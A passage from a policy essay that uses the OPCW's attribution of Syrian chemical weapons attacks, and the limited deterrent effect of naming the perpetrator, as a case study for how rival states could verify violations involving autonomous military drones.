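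A and B could use an incidents agreement along their coast or border, where their patrols meet in peacetime. It would do little for the city, because rules for encounters between craft don't cover a drone diving at a market. The agreement's regular meetings are still worth copying. If officers from both sides met each month to review all disputed flights, A could raise a pattern of silent radio links before anyone had died.

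### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria is the closest available test of whether identifying violations helps to deter them, because investigators worked there for years while the government faced threats of force. President Obama warned Syria against using chemical weapons in August 2012. The sarin attack near Damascus came a year later, followed by a deal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in September 2013, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October. The declared stockpile was gone by August 2014.

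The deal let Syria keep chlorine because people need it to purify water, although the convention forbids its use as a weapon. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) found that government forces put it in improvised bombs, many based on the barrel bombs their helicopters already dropped. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, so an attack was less likely to make international headlines. A would face the same problem with B's drones, because counting them cannot show how B uses them.

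Schneider and Lütkefend counted at least 336 chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. They attributed about 98 percent to the Syrian government and the rest to Islamic State. About 90 percent of the attacks came after August 2013, and at least 89 percent used chlorine. Clingendael (2018), a Dutch research institute, cited lower counts of 85 from Human Rights Watch, 130 from the French foreign ministry and 212 from the Syrian Archive. The counts differ because the organisations required different amounts of evidence and found different evidence. Schneider and Lütkefend started with 498 reports and rejected 162, so a government that responded to every report would have been wrong or unable to justify its response about a third of the time.

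The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, set up a fact-finding mission in April 2014. The mission could establish that someone had used chlorine but could not say who. A joint team with the UN, created in August 2015, had authority to name those responsible. By October 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions the following February. The team later blamed the government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, which expired that November.

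On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma, near Damascus, and 43 people died. Inspectors from the fact-finding mission reached the town after delays, but they had no authority to name a perpetrator. The convention's members gave the OPCW that authority in June, and a new team started work a year later. In January 2023, almost five years after the attack, the team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. It had reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples (OPCW, 2023).

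Syria had refused to let this team visit the sites, although the convention and a Security Council resolution obliged it to cooperate. Syria and Russia maintained that the attack was staged. The investigators tested several of their theories, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and that the gas had come from a nearby warehouse, and found nothing to support them (Lincoln Daily News, *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*). This was the new team's fifth finding against Syria (Rozei, 2023, *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*). The team's mandate was only to establish facts, and it left the member states to make any formal finding that Syria had broken the convention.

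### Whether identification changed behaviour

Naming the Syrian government did not stop the attacks. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun came more than seven months after the joint team first blamed the government for using chlorine. The United States, Britain and France relied on their own intelligence and did not wait for investigators before responding with force. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after Khan Shaykhun, and all three countries struck Syrian government sites a week after Douma.

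The strikes may have had more effect than the findings, but the evidence is mixed. Chlorine attacks continued in the year after the 2017 strike, and Human Rights Watch judged international efforts at deterrence ineffective. An analysis on EA WorldView argues that the strikes of 2017 and 2018 restored deterrence, since no new sarin attacks followed the first and no new chlorine attacks followed the second. However, the US government concluded in 2019 that Syria had used chlorine again that May. Even if chlorine attacks almost stopped after Douma, the Syrian government also had less need for them. Gizmodo noted that the lull coincided with the war turning strongly in Assad's favour.

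Foreign governments responded to roughly 330 government attacks with only two rounds of strikes. Both followed filmed attacks that killed dozens of people, so in effect these governments were enforcing an effect line. A Syrian commander could reasonably conclude that a chlorine bomb that injured twenty people would go unpunished. B would likewise conclude that less harmful violations would go unpunished if A responded only when an autonomous drone hit a crowded market.

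Better identification could not have solved that problem, because Western governments seldom doubted who was responsible. They disagreed with Russia about the facts and among themselves about whether to act. We can therefore learn less from this case about situations like A's, in which the facts are uncertain and a good investigation might change A's own decision.

It does show that a fact-finding body needs, before the first incident, authority to name the perpetrator, trained staff, and an agreed right of entry, with a rule that partners may count a refusal as evidence. The body should also publish in stages. Within two weeks it could report what had hit the market and whether the drone had a receiver, and it could report later on who gave the order. A could base a temporary suspension on the first report and a long embargo on the second. No single government should be able to end the body's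 mandate, as Russia did in 2017.

### What governments have accepted for military AI

By late 2026 governments had agreed to very little that would make violations involving military AI easier to identify. The broadest commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and sixty countries have endorsed. It calls on them to test their systems and make the underlying methods auditable by their own defence personnel, but it gives foreign inspectors no rights and is not legally binding. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons does not provide for inspections either, and the Geneva talks have not yet produced an agreement that could.

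The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the Pacific adopted in 2014, already covers part of the problem. It mentions uncrewed aircraft, though Shugart thinks it needs updating for fully autonomous ones. The agreement on autonomous incidents is still a proposal, and no rival armies are known to exchange sealed records of their attacks. Horowitz thinks one obstacle is that sharing information can reveal capabilities or help an opponent make its own systems more reliable. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

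A and B would not have to wait for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes in the meantime. They could begin with the drone units around one city, each sending its hashes to the same neutral government. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before inspections of their long-range ones.
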